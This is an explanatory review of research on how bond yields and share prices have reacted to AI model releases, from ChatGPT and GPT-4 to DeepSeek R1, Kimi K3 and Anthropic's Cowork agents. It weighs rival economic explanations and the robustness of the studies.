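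*Economic impacts of foundation models experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that bond yields fell by up to 51 basis points around early announcements such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which sent investors towards safe assets. A fall of that size around GPT-4 would probably be due more to the banking crisis than to the model.

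Andrews and Farboodi checked for such coincidences in several ways. The results are similar when they leave out any one release. When they leave out two or three, yields still fall around the faster releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer significant. They also control for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, and they draw placebo dates from the calendars of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. In each of these checks, the falls around faster releases remain significant at longer maturities.

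These checks make it unlikely that one event or one kind of scheduled announcement explains the whole pattern. They are less able to rule out a few unscheduled shocks that happened to coincide with clusters of releases. The 2025 versions of the paper excluded 2025 from the main sample, partly because of that year's tariff announcements, but more than half the dates in the 2026 version are from 2025. Yields fell around the faster releases in each of three periods (2022–2023, 2024 and 2025), but each period has few events.

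Choosing the dates also involves judgement. Between September 2025 and July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi moved the release of Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024 and that of Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025. They also replaced the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 with its preview in September. Companies often announce a model, offer a preview and open it to everyone on different dates, so each choice is defensible. But moving a date by seven to twelve weeks largely changes which yield movements fall within the window. Yields fell with either set of dates, which is mildly reassuring.

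In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether yields moved by more than usual around releases, regardless of direction. The movements were of ordinary size, though mostly downward. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large movements in both directions, because releases should give investors more news about AI than ordinary days do.

If yields usually fall around AI releases, that is hard to reconcile with an efficient market. Investors who know the pattern should buy bonds before the next release, until the pattern disappears. But they may not have known the pattern, which became public only in July 2025, or the release dates, which companies often keep secret. Investors could also have been surprised in the same direction many times in a row, but this becomes less plausible with every release.

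### Testing the rival explanations

If the releases did lower yields, the data fit poorly with the simplest explanation, which is that AI disappointed investors. Investors who cut their growth forecasts because a model was worse than expected should have done so mainly around the 13 slower releases.

Investors might instead have been impressed by the models and worried about the consequences. In MIT Sloan's article, Farboodi suggests that they may expect AI to displace workers, so that inequality rises and total consumption does not grow, though she says that she and Andrews have no specific evidence for this. Corporate bonds offer some evidence against this explanation. Investors who expect a weaker economy usually demand higher yields on corporate bonds relative to government bonds, because more companies would default. Andrews and Farboodi find that this difference, called the corporate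 spread, narrowed slightly but not significantly around the faster releases. It widened significantly around the slower ones, which suggests that holders of corporate debt see slower AI progress as bad news.

Maresca's model, in which worried workers put their savings into safe bonds, avoids this problem because the economy as a whole can still do well. The fall in yields on both Treasuries and high-quality corporate bonds would fit a general demand for safe assets. However, Maresca predicts only a small fall in yields even if AI automates most labour, so repeated falls of around 10 basis points after releases are too large to fit the model. Testing the idea properly would require data on who bought the bonds. Andrews and Farboodi find no unusual trading volume in Treasuries around either group of releases, but prices can change without much trading.

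In Caballero's model, good news about AI makes the owners of capital richer, and their extra saving lowers long-term rates. Share prices should then rise around faster releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved as they did around placebo dates. This is weak evidence against Caballero's explanation. Nvidia's share price often moves by several per cent in a day, which could hide a modest effect, and much of the new wealth may have gone to the owners of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose shares the public could not buy during this period.

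The yield changes across maturities are a bigger problem for Caballero's model, which implies that short-term yields should rise when long-term yields fall. Around the faster releases, real yields fell at all maturities, and two-year TIPS yields fell more than 20-year ones.

Explanations based on the distant future do not easily account for that finding. A belief about the economy in 2045 gives investors no reason to pay more for a bond that matures in 2027. In the 2025 article from MIT Sloan, Farboodi took the lack of large changes in short-term yields as a sign that investors expected AI's effects in a few years, not immediately. The later data suggest otherwise. Investors may have expected AI to lead the Federal Reserve to cut rates soon, or the releases may have coincided with unrelated news about monetary policy.

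If good news about AI makes US government debt safer, as Kung and colleagues argue, the price of insurance against a US default should fall. Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of five-year default insurance mostly followed its placebo average, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Corporate spreads should also have widened if Treasuries became safer and companies did not, but they did not widen around the faster releases. AI might also have made heavily exposed companies safer, which would hide the effect of safer Treasuries on spreads.

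Default insurance is an incomplete test because the United States is more likely to reduce its debts through inflation than to miss a payment. Kung and colleagues report that expected inflation and the term premium both fell around the releases in their sample, and that the spread on the safest corporate bonds rose very slightly, as their argument predicts. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to lower term premiums. But lower inflation cannot explain why TIPS yields fell. A lower term premium would be consistent with the budget argument, but equally consistent with demand for safe long-term bonds rising for some other reason.

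The budget argument requires much smaller changes in belief than the household model. Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth lowers yields by 70 basis points. That estimate is doubtful, but if it is right, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release to lower yields by 9 basis points.

The falls in yields directly contradict only one mechanism, investment demand. If investors expected companies to borrow more to build data centres, yields should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Raj Chetty showing that good news about future productivity can also lower interest rates, if companies wait to learn more before making irreversible investments. AI companies have hardly waited, since they have borrowed and built very quickly, but other companies might be waiting to see which AI systems are worth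 adopting.

### How the authors' conclusion changed

In the first versions of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi drew a stronger conclusion from less data. In July 2025, they studied 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. They wrote in the abstract that new models had led investors to reduce their growth expectations, their estimates of existential risk, or both, and that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth.

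By September, Andrews and Farboodi had changed the title from a statement, *Pricing Transformative AI*, to a question and removed the reference to pessimism. They also corrected their figure for the fall in the annual probability of doom or bliss from 0.132 to 0.208 points per release, or 3.12 points over the 15 releases. They had calculated the July figure from a longer sample than the one they described.

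Andrews and Farboodi still wrote in the September abstract that the falls in yields corresponded to lower expected growth or a lower probability of extreme outcomes, and some readers took this as evidence against transformative AI. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution answered the question in the paper's title with "No" and quoted the abstract below. But Andrews and Farboodi wrote in the paper that investors did take the possibility seriously, because AI news was moving the prices of bonds unrelated to AI companies.

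In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi no longer say which way beliefs moved. This version uses twice as many release dates, and its estimated fall in the annual probability of doom or bliss is less than half as large as before, at 0.098 points per release. They present lower growth expectations as one of several possible explanations, along with those of Maresca, Caballero, and Kung and colleagues, and say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. In the abstract, they now conclude only that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI".

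Yields could have fallen even if investors didn't expect transformative AI in the broad sense used by Andrews and Farboodi, who count any large and sustained effect on living standards. Investors who expected AI to improve the government's budget slightly, or to bring the next interest-rate cut forward by a few months, would also have had a reason to buy Treasuries when a better model came out.

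## How share prices moved after the release of ChatGPT

Bond yields depend on expectations for the whole economy, whereas share prices also reflect which companies investors expect to gain or lose. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, shares in US firms whose employees did the most work that ChatGPT could speed up gained about 5% relative to shares in firms whose employees did the least. Eisfeldt and colleagues reported this in a paper they have revised several times since May 2023. The result holds up in many of their checks, but it comes from a single event, and more than half of the gain came in a week with major news about US inflation and interest rates.

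### From job tasks to firms

The measure of labour exposure starts from O\*NET, a US database that breaks 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, score each task from its description, using rules developed by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors. A task scores 1 if ChatGPT alone can at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built on top of such a model, and 0 otherwise. Writing code for websites scores 1, reviewing a restaurant's financial transactions scores 0.5, and connecting air-conditioning equipment scores 0. Overall, 14% of tasks score 1 and 22% score 0.5.

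The language model only sorts tasks into categories, as a research assistant could. The rules state what such models can do, so it doesn't have to assess its own abilities. Eisfeldt and colleagues had human assistants score some of the tasks, and their scores closely matched the model's.

An occupation's score is the simple average of its task scores. Telemarketers score 0.96, computer programmers 0.85 and stonemasons 0. A firm's score is the average across its employees' occupations in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The company Revelio Labs compiled the occupation data from LinkedIn and other online profiles.

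Suppose a company that sells and installs office equipment has 40 order clerks, 20 programmers and 40 installers. The clerks' job has 20 tasks, of which six score 1, eight score 0.5 and six score 0, so the occupation scores (6 + 4) / 20 = 0.5. If programmers score 0.85 and installers 0, the firm's labour exposure is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.37

That is close to the average for listed US firms, 0.36. Four-fifths of firms score between 0.28 and 0.44. Among the 100 largest, IBM has the highest score, at 0.49, and Starbucks the lowest, at 0.12.

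Weighting occupations by number of workers can understate the possible savings if the exposed workers are well paid. If each programmer in the example earns twice as much as a clerk or an installer, weighting by pay raises the firm's score from 0.37 to 0.45. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) uses payroll weights for Canadian firms. It also compares the scores from Eloundou's team with an older index of AI exposure and finds a correlation of 0.85 across US occupations, so the ranking depends little on who does the scoring.

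The data on firms' workforces look less reliable. Textile mills have an average exposure score of 0.42, the same as data-processing companies and well above hospitals, at 0.30. Yet white-collar jobs average 0.40 and blue-collar and service jobs only 0.09, so a typical mill would need almost no factory workers to score 0.42. Probably few mill workers have online profiles, and the data mostly cover office staff. Random errors of this kind would make a link between exposure and share returns harder to find.

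### The Artificial-Minus-Human portfolio

Eisfeldt and colleagues ranked firms by exposure on 29 November 2022 and divided them into five groups, using the scores of firms on the New York Stock Exchange to set the boundaries. They weighted the firms in each group by market value. The Artificial-Minus-Human portfolio buys the most exposed group and sells short an equal amount of the least exposed one. It makes money when the most exposed group's shares return more than the least exposed group's, whether the market rises or falls.

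Over the 11 trading days from 30 November to 14 December, the most exposed group returned an average of 0.28% a day above the risk-free interest rate, and the least exposed group returned 0.17% a day below it. The gap between them averaged 0.45% a day, or 0.44% after adjusting for how strongly each group usually moves with the market. An investor who bought 100 dollars of the most exposed group and sold short 100 dollars of the least exposed would have made about 5 dollars over the period.

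The gain persisted, and in the first version of the paper, from May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that the portfolio had earned over 9% by 31 March 2023. Some of this came in early March, just before OpenAI released GPT-4. In a conference talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), Schubert described this second rise as another revaluation of exposed firms. Eisfeldt and colleagues did not run an event study of it because investors already knew that GPT-4 was coming. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank also moved share prices that month, so the 9% figure is a much weaker measure of AI's effect than the 5%.

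Returns did not rise steadily with exposure. The middle group gained 0.14% a day, but the next group up in exposure gained only 0.04%. The result therefore depends heavily on the most and least exposed groups and, because large firms have more weight, on a few companies within them.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, made up nearly half the combined value of the 15 highest-scoring firms among the 100 largest. Tesla was the most valuable of the 15 lowest-scoring firms. Its shares fell by about 13% during the two weeks, when Elon Musk was selling billions of dollars' worth of them. This fall probably had little to do with ChatGPT, but if Tesla made up a tenth of the least exposed group, it would alone account for more than one of the five percentage points.

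Eisfeldt and colleagues also compared 2,085 individual firms, again giving large ones more weight. They calculate that a firm with labour exposure one standard deviation higher gained 1.7 percentage points more. That figure uses a standard deviation of 0.078, but their summary table gives 0.066 for these firms, which would make the gain 1.4 points. The relationship barely changes when they control for firms' size, profitability, debt and other characteristics. Exposure accounts for only 5% of the variation in firms' returns over those two weeks.

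### Inflation and interest-rate news

A lot of other news came out during the two-week window. On 30 November, the day of ChatGPT's release, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that the Fed could soon slow its interest-rate increases, and US shares rose by about 3%. On 13 December, official figures showed lower inflation than expected. The next day the Fed raised rates by half a percentage point, after four increases of three-quarters of a point.

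News about interest rates could easily affect firms exposed to AI differently from others. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Iscenko and Millet showing that highly exposed occupations are concentrated in sectors sensitive to interest rates, such as information, finance and professional services. Shares in fast-growing companies also tend to gain most when investors expect lower rates.

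The table compares the portfolio's returns over different periods. Each total is the average daily return multiplied by the number of trading days in the period. The last column shows the daily return adjusted for five common patterns in share prices, including the difference between fast-growing companies and cheaper, slower-growing ones.

| Period | Trading days | Daily return | Approximate total | Daily return after adjustment |
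|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November – 7 December | 7 | 0.25% | 1.7% | 0.22% |
| 30 November – 14 December (main result) | 11 | 0.45% | 5.0% | 0.35% |
| 29 November – 21 December | 17 | 0.26% | 4.4% | 0.26% |
| 14–29 November and 15–29 December | 21 | −0.09% | −1.9% | −0.05% |

The portfolio had gained only about 1.7% by 7 December, so roughly three of the five percentage points it gained came between 8 and 14 December. The exact figure depends on the portfolio's return on 29 November, a day that only the shorter window includes.

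Share prices may have responded to ChatGPT with a delay. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, but many investors probably took much longer than two weeks to work out which companies could use it. Nvidia's share price did not double until 2023, and the proportion of S&P 500 companies discussing generative AI on quarterly investor calls rose from under 5% to 27% only in the first quarter after the release. However, Twitter mentions of ChatGPT passed 100,000 a day within a few days and had fallen to about half that by the end of the two weeks. The portfolio's largest gains came as public attention was fading and inflation news was arriving.

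The paper's main defence against this explanation is the five-pattern adjustment. It uses the previous six months to estimate how each group normally moves with each pattern, then subtracts the return this predicts. This reduces the gain from 0.45% to 0.35% a day, which is about 3.9% over the two weeks. The usual advantage of growth companies in a rally therefore seems to explain about a fifth of the gain. The adjustment would miss any response to interest-rate news that differed from the usual patterns. It also assumes that the estimates from the previous six months, when interest rates were rising quickly, still held in December.

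Eisfeldt and colleagues found no significant gain or loss in the surrounding weeks. Judging by the daily movements on those days, the portfolio would typically gain or lose about 1.6% over 11 trading days, so a gain of 5% is unusual. But 21 days are too few to show how often such gains happen for other reasons. A placebo test like Andrews and Farboodi's could use earlier two-week periods that also contained an inflation report and a Fed meeting. Schubert has put the exposure scores for firms and occupations online, so other researchers could run this test.

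The economist Olivier Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, asked whether a country without access to ChatGPT could serve as another check. If exposed firms there had gained just as much in December 2022, something other than ChatGPT was probably responsible. The comparison would be imperfect, because a firm's value can rise if investors expect it to get access later. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, which allows a similar test of how share prices respond when firms lose access.

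### Separating work from products

Nvidia has one of the highest labour exposures of any large company, at 0.47, because it employs many engineers and programmers. But investors value it mainly for its chips. If many exposed firms also sell AI products, the portfolio's gain may have little to do with their workforces.

Eisfeldt and colleagues first removed the information and professional services sectors, which include Microsoft. The adjusted return was 0.38% a day, slightly higher than with all firms. This rules out Microsoft as the explanation, but chipmakers count as manufacturers in official statistics, so they remain in the sample. Seven of the 15 large firms with the highest exposure are left, and four of them (Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm and AMD) make up about two-thirds of the seven firms' combined value.

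The study also split each industry into thirds by exposure. Shares in the most exposed third beat those in the least exposed third by 0.31% a day, almost the same gap as when all firms were split together, so differences between industries cannot explain the gain. Differences in products still could, because the official industries are broad. Nvidia's, computer and electronic products, also includes the weapons maker Northrop Grumman.

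The most direct test controls for four measures of product exposure. The first is GPT-3.5 Turbo's assessment, based on firms' annual reports, of whether their products would benefit from generative AI. The second is the number of mentions of AI in the same reports. The third is the share of a firm's employees who list AI skills on their résumés, and the fourth is whether the firm is on a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to benefit soon from AI. Goldman Sachs published the list in August 2023, when it was already clear which shares had risen, so controlling for it is a demanding check.

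Three of the four measures predict higher returns when tested one at a time, so investors did reward firms with AI products. When all four are included, labour exposure still has an effect, but the estimate is about two-fifths smaller than in the within-industry comparison that omits them, and only just statistically significant. Part of the drop may come from excluding the third of firms that lack some of the data. Eisfeldt and colleagues call the reduction modest because they compare the result with an estimate that does not control for industry.

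### Core tasks and company data

To find out whether investors expected AI to replace workers or help them, Eisfeldt and colleagues treated exposure through core tasks as a sign of replacement and exposure through supplemental tasks as a sign of help. O\*NET classes a task as core if it is both relevant and important to the occupation.

For each firm, they calculated the proportion of its labour exposure that came from supplemental tasks, and allowed the effect of exposure on share returns to vary with that proportion. The next table shows what their estimates imply for a firm whose exposure is one standard deviation (0.066) higher.

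| Proportion of exposure from supplemental tasks | Extra share return over the event window |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 points |
| 13% (lower than in nine-tenths of firms) | 0.8 points |
| 19% (the median firm) | about 0 |
| 29% (higher than in nine-tenths of firms) | −1.2 points |

The paper emphasizes the top row, where the gain is three-quarters larger than its average estimate. It concludes that investors valued exposed firms more highly because they expected AI to replace labour. But the typical firm's exposure is not limited to core tasks, and for the median firm, higher exposure made almost no difference. According to these estimates, the whole gain came from firms whose exposure was unusually concentrated in core tasks.

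The bottom row is harder to explain. AI that helps workers should also raise a firm's value, or at least not reduce it. Dessaint pointed out that the estimates imply a large loss for a firm with only supplemental exposure, and said he found this hard to understand. Such a firm is far outside the range of the data, but the effect is already negative for many real firms. Competitors and customers may capture the benefits when AI makes workers more productive. Or firms with much supplemental exposure, which depends on their mix of occupations, may have lost value for unrelated reasons.

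Dessaint also suspected that the conclusion came partly from how exposure was measured. A task counts as exposed if AI can do the same work in half the time, which is close to a definition of saving labour. If AI instead let an employee do something new, or do the same task better, the task might score 0. He acknowledged that this has no easy fix, since researchers have to define exposure before they can study its effects.

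The effect of exposure on returns also seems to depend on a firm's data. Eisfeldt and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate firms' data from 0 to 3, based on their annual reports. For firms rated 0, exposure had no significant effect on returns. For firms rated 2, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with an extra return of about 2.6 points. They found a similar pattern when they estimated firms' data from the number of employees with data-management skills.

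These results are less secure than the main one. The estimate based on employees' skills has a correlation of 0.58 with labour exposure, which makes the two hard to separate. According to the published table, these calculations control for industry, but they explain only 11% to 12% of the variation in returns, while a simpler calculation that does control for industry explains 36%. The industry controls may therefore be missing. If so, the data ratings could partly reflect differences between industries, such as software and railways.

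### Hiring, profits and earnings forecasts

If investors expected exposed firms to save on labour, those firms should later have hired fewer people for exposed jobs. Eisfeldt and colleagues checked this with online job advertisements from January 2022 to August 2023. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher fell by about 8% relative to those for less exposed occupations. The estimates imply a fall of 14% if all the exposure came from core tasks and a rise of 8% if it all came from supplemental ones.

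More exposed firms also cut advertisements for the most exposed occupations by about 11% relative to less exposed firms. Their employment in those occupations fell by only 0.6%, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. The paper's introduction reports that hourly wages fell by 0.6% in more exposed occupations, but the detailed results show a fall of about 0.5% that is not statistically significant. The fall in wages was statistically significant only where exposure came mainly from core tasks.

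Interest rates are again a rival explanation. Iscenko and Millet found that advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, around the time the Fed began raising rates sharply. The paper's comparison of different occupations within the same firm and month gives results similar to its main comparison, so the main result does not simply reflect struggling firms that cut all hiring. But this check cannot rule out that firms had been cutting back on programmers and office staff since mid-2022, which would also lower the average after November relative to the average before. In his May 2026 talk, Schubert said that most studies had so far found relatively small effects on employment.

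In the six months after the release, stock analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share by 11 cents more, or about 2.6%, for firms with exposure one standard deviation higher. They did not significantly change their relative earnings forecasts for 2024 or 2025. Sales forecasts did not change significantly either, which fits the idea that analysts expected lower costs rather than more business.

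Analysts also raised their forecasts of long-term earnings growth by about one percentage point a year, although this estimate is statistically weak. Eisfeldt and colleagues calculate that the new forecasts together would justify a 6.7% increase in a firm's value, about four times the 1.7% they attribute to the share-price reaction. Investors may have been more cautious than analysts, but the calculation is also very sensitive to the long-term growth forecast, which it applies in full for several years and then phases out over almost a decade.

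Actual profits moved in the same direction. Between the release and September 2024, firms with exposure one standard deviation higher earned more gross profit each quarter, by about 0.13% of their assets. This was an increase of about 2%, since gross profit averaged 5.8% of assets. However, gross profit is sales minus the direct cost of what a firm sells, so much of the payroll for administration, marketing and management is not subtracted. A firm that used ChatGPT to save on office work might therefore show no increase in gross profit.

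Exposed firms became more likely to adopt generative AI. Schubert reported that by the end of 2024 they mentioned generative AI skills in a larger share of their job advertisements. Firms that already had many technically skilled workers and managers were the most likely to put potential uses into practice. This makes it more plausible that investors were right to favour firms with good data.

### Changes between versions

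The main estimate has hardly changed since 2023. It was 0.4% a day in May 2023, 0.43% that November and 0.44% in later drafts. The abstract of the current revision gives the total as 5%. The explanation has changed more. The May 2023 draft took no position on whether AI would replace workers or help them. The November draft added data on hiring and wages, and argued that replacement was the more important effect.

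The first version also reported that publishing and computing shares rose in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, while finance and transport shares fell. These differences between industries were larger than the later emphasis on a broad labour effect might suggest. Within finance, though, the more exposed firms did much better than the less exposed ones. Eisfeldt and Schubert (2024), in *AI and Finance*, stress that ChatGPT affected companies in every industry, not only in technology.

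In the November 2023 version, Eisfeldt and colleagues wrote that the overall market fell by more than 4% during the window. It cannot have fallen that much on the dates they use, because even the least exposed group, which did worst, lost only about 1.9%. They also reported that differences between industries explained 18% of the variation in exposure, compared with 31% in a later version. Neither discrepancy affects the main result, which depends only on the difference between the most and least exposed groups.

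### What a 5% revaluation implies

A gain of 5% is small compared with what AI could save these firms. For example, a firm might have sales of 100, wages of 50 and a profit of 10. The average exposure score is 0.445 in the most exposed group and 0.261 in the least exposed group, a difference of 0.184. If the firm moved from the lower score to the higher one, another 9.2 of its wage bill would be exposed to AI. If AI halved the cost of that work and the firm kept all the savings, its profit would rise by 4.6, or 46%.

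Investors raised the relative value of exposed firms by about a ninth of the potential savings. They may have expected firms to keep a ninth of those savings, or thought there was a one-in-nine chance that firms would keep them all. Either belief was reasonable for a useful office technology, since its costs were still unclear and competitors might take away the benefits.

The potential savings are also far from transformative. Schubert applied the same approach to all US workers and estimated savings of about 1 trillion dollars a year from the AI models of 2023, less than 4% of US GDP at the time. Realizing the full amount would have raised GDP once by a few per cent, whereas transformative AI, as Chow and colleagues define it, would raise GDP by 30% every year.

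The portfolio could not have detected such a belief anyway, because it measures only differences in returns between firms. If news of explosive growth or a risk of extinction had lowered all share prices by 20%, and exposed firms had also gained 5% relative to the others, the portfolio would have earned roughly what it did in December 2022. The level of share prices at the time is no more informative, because the average return across the five groups was about 0.7% over the two weeks, and Powell's speech alone moved the market by more than that.

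The Artificial-Minus-Human portfolio might even lose money if AI could do every job. The scores rank firms by what a language model could do in 2023, when it could help IBM's programmers but not make coffee at Starbucks. If investors came to expect robots that could do both, Starbucks would have more work left to automate than IBM, and the ranking could reverse. A rise in the portfolio therefore fits best with investors expecting AI that is good at office work but not much else.

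Firms can gain relative value even if investors don't expect higher profits. At a 2025 conference in Hong Kong, Paul Whelan discussed Eisfeldt and colleagues' work and asked whether the gain came from expected profits or from the rate at which investors discount them. He cited research by Pástor and Veronesi showing that greater uncertainty about a firm's future profitability can raise its value.

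Uncertainty about a firm's growth can raise its share price even if expected growth stays the same. Suppose investors discount a firm's profits at 8% and expect them to grow by 3% a year, so that its shares are worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.03), or 20 times this year's profit. If news convinces them that growth will be either 1.9% or 4.1%, with equal probability, expected growth is still 3%. But the shares would be worth 16.4 times profit in one case and 25.6 in the other, an average of 21, or 5% more than before. The increase in analysts' forecasts suggests that expected profits did rise after the release of ChatGPT, but uncertainty about its effect on exposed firms could have contributed to the gain in their share prices.

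Whelan recommended testing the portfolio on more events, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's model releases, instead of refining the analysis of a single event. Later data suggest that investors have not always ranked firms by labour exposure. Borri and colleagues find that the link between share prices and growth in AI use is most positive in retail, where labour exposure is among the lowest of any industry.

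## How AI news has revalued firms since 2025

Eisfeldt and colleagues found that in late 2022 investors favoured firms whose employees could save time with ChatGPT. Software makers and data providers employ many such people, but in early 2026 they lost a large part of their value. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, seemed able to replace their products. Since 2025, investors appear to have cared less about a firm's workforce than about what it sells and where it stands in the AI supply chain. Most of the evidence for this comes from a few days of large share price moves, when other news also arrived.

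### Whether the pattern of 2022 lasted

The broadest test, by Borri and colleagues, covers 65 model releases. They ranked US firms by how closely their share prices had moved with growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compared the top and bottom fifths around each release. For the 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the top fifth gained 1.7 percentage points more than the bottom fifth from the release to five trading days later. Adjusting for common patterns in share prices cuts this gap to 0.9 points, which is only marginally significant. The gap was smaller around the 36 releases by other companies.

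Investors seem to have learned something from the major releases. At most 29 of the 108 weeks in the sample contained one, but more than half of the total gain from buying the top fifth and selling short the bottom fifth came in those weeks. As with bond yields, part of the movement came before the releases.

The gains did not follow labour exposure. Borri and colleagues converted their results into scores for occupations, based on which industries employ them. Existing measures of how much AI could do in each occupation explain less than 2% of the variation in these scores. Occupations with more analytical work, which language models do well, tended to score lower. If investors had still been ranking firms as they did in December 2022, the scores should have matched the existing measures much more closely.

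Thirteen weekly returns are too few to estimate a share's response precisely, so chance affects the ranking considerably. Over the whole period, AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, had the most positive link to AI use of any S&P 500 company, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the most negative. AMD, which makes AI chips, was also near the bottom.

Investors may still care about labour savings that occupation scores measure badly. In a separate paper on hiring, Borri and colleagues estimated how closely firms' share prices had moved with the use of AI agents up to September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent. Where this link was one standard deviation stronger, job advertisements grew 4.7% less over the next six months, mainly because firms advertised fewer junior positions. Occupation scores did not predict the change. Share prices may therefore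 have contained some information about which firms would use agents instead of hiring, but the link explains only about 1% of the variation in job advertising.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million to train the underlying model, excluding earlier research, compared with an estimated $79 million or so for GPT-4.

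A week after the release, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Cheaper AI hurts chip makers only if customers do not increase their use enough to make up for it. Suppose the computing needed for each task falls to a tenth. Customers would need half as many chips as before if they ran five times as many tasks, but three times as many chips if they ran 30 times as many tasks. For Nvidia to lose 17% of its value, investors only had to see a one-in-three chance that its future profits would halve.

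Companies that buy computing power should have gained, and some did. Meta rose by 1.9% and Amazon by 0.2%, while the S&P 500 fell by 1.5%. But Microsoft and Alphabet, which also buy many chips, fell by 2.1% and 4.2%. Both sell AI models or computing power as well, so a cheap rival could also reduce their income.

Share prices showed little sign that investors expected a large benefit for the rest of the economy. The S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $50 trillion, so Nvidia's loss alone accounts for over one percentage point of the index's fall. Other chip makers fell too, so the remaining companies were roughly unchanged on average. Investors may still have believed that R1 had brought explosive growth closer, because higher interest rates could have offset the effect of higher expected profits on share prices.

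Demand for chips kept growing. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Investors may still have judged the risk reasonably in January 2025, because an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen.

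It is harder to explain why the fall came a month after DeepSeek published its training cost in December 2024. The main change in the last week before the fall was that DeepSeek drew more public attention. By 27 January, its app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store (*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, 2026). Investors may have needed time to check DeepSeek's claims, or many of them may have noticed the company only when everyone else did.

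Taboga measures returns over a single trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's 17% fall was far outside its normal daily range, so it was probably not a coincidence. The S&P 500's 1.5% fall was much less unusual.

### A second Chinese model with different losers

In July 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Like R1, it came close to the best American models, but Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, more than some slightly weaker models cost. The table gives Taboga's figures for both episodes.

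| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX index of chip makers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount, but this time the biggest losers were Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend on selling AI models. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring open model until Kimi K3 appeared. Alibaba also develops open models, but it has many other businesses, and its shares hardly fell.

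Taboga argues that R1 changed what investors believed about the cost of producing AI, whereas Kimi K3 only added a competitor at the existing price. On this view, the July losses reflect simple product exposure, with the new product hurting its closest substitutes most. Taboga does not adjust the returns for other news, which in July included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. That news could explain Nvidia's 4.6% loss, but hardly Zhipu's 35%.

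### AI agents and the software sell-off

Until 2026, many investors expected software and data companies to benefit from AI. That changed after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Software shares were falling by mid-January, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026). On 30 January, Anthropic added plug-ins that let Cowork automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks.

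The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18% during trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reports that LegalZoom fell by over 15%. Two days later, Anthropic released a model aimed at financial work, and financial-services shares also fell.

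A rational investor could have sold Thomson Reuters shares without expecting AI to destroy the company. If investors discount its profits at 8% and cut their forecast of permanent growth from 4% to 3.1% a year, the shares lose 18% of their value. The shares would fall just as much if investors saw an 18% chance that AI would wipe out the company's profits.

The Artificial-Minus-Human portfolio would tend to buy software and data companies because of their staff, but in early 2026 investors evidently cared more about the threat to the companies' sales. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* describes a similar change that the analysis firm Prometeia found across the services sector, where investors' response to news about generative AI turned from positive to negative. Prometeia attributes the change partly to worries about the cost of AI investment and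 its uncertain returns.

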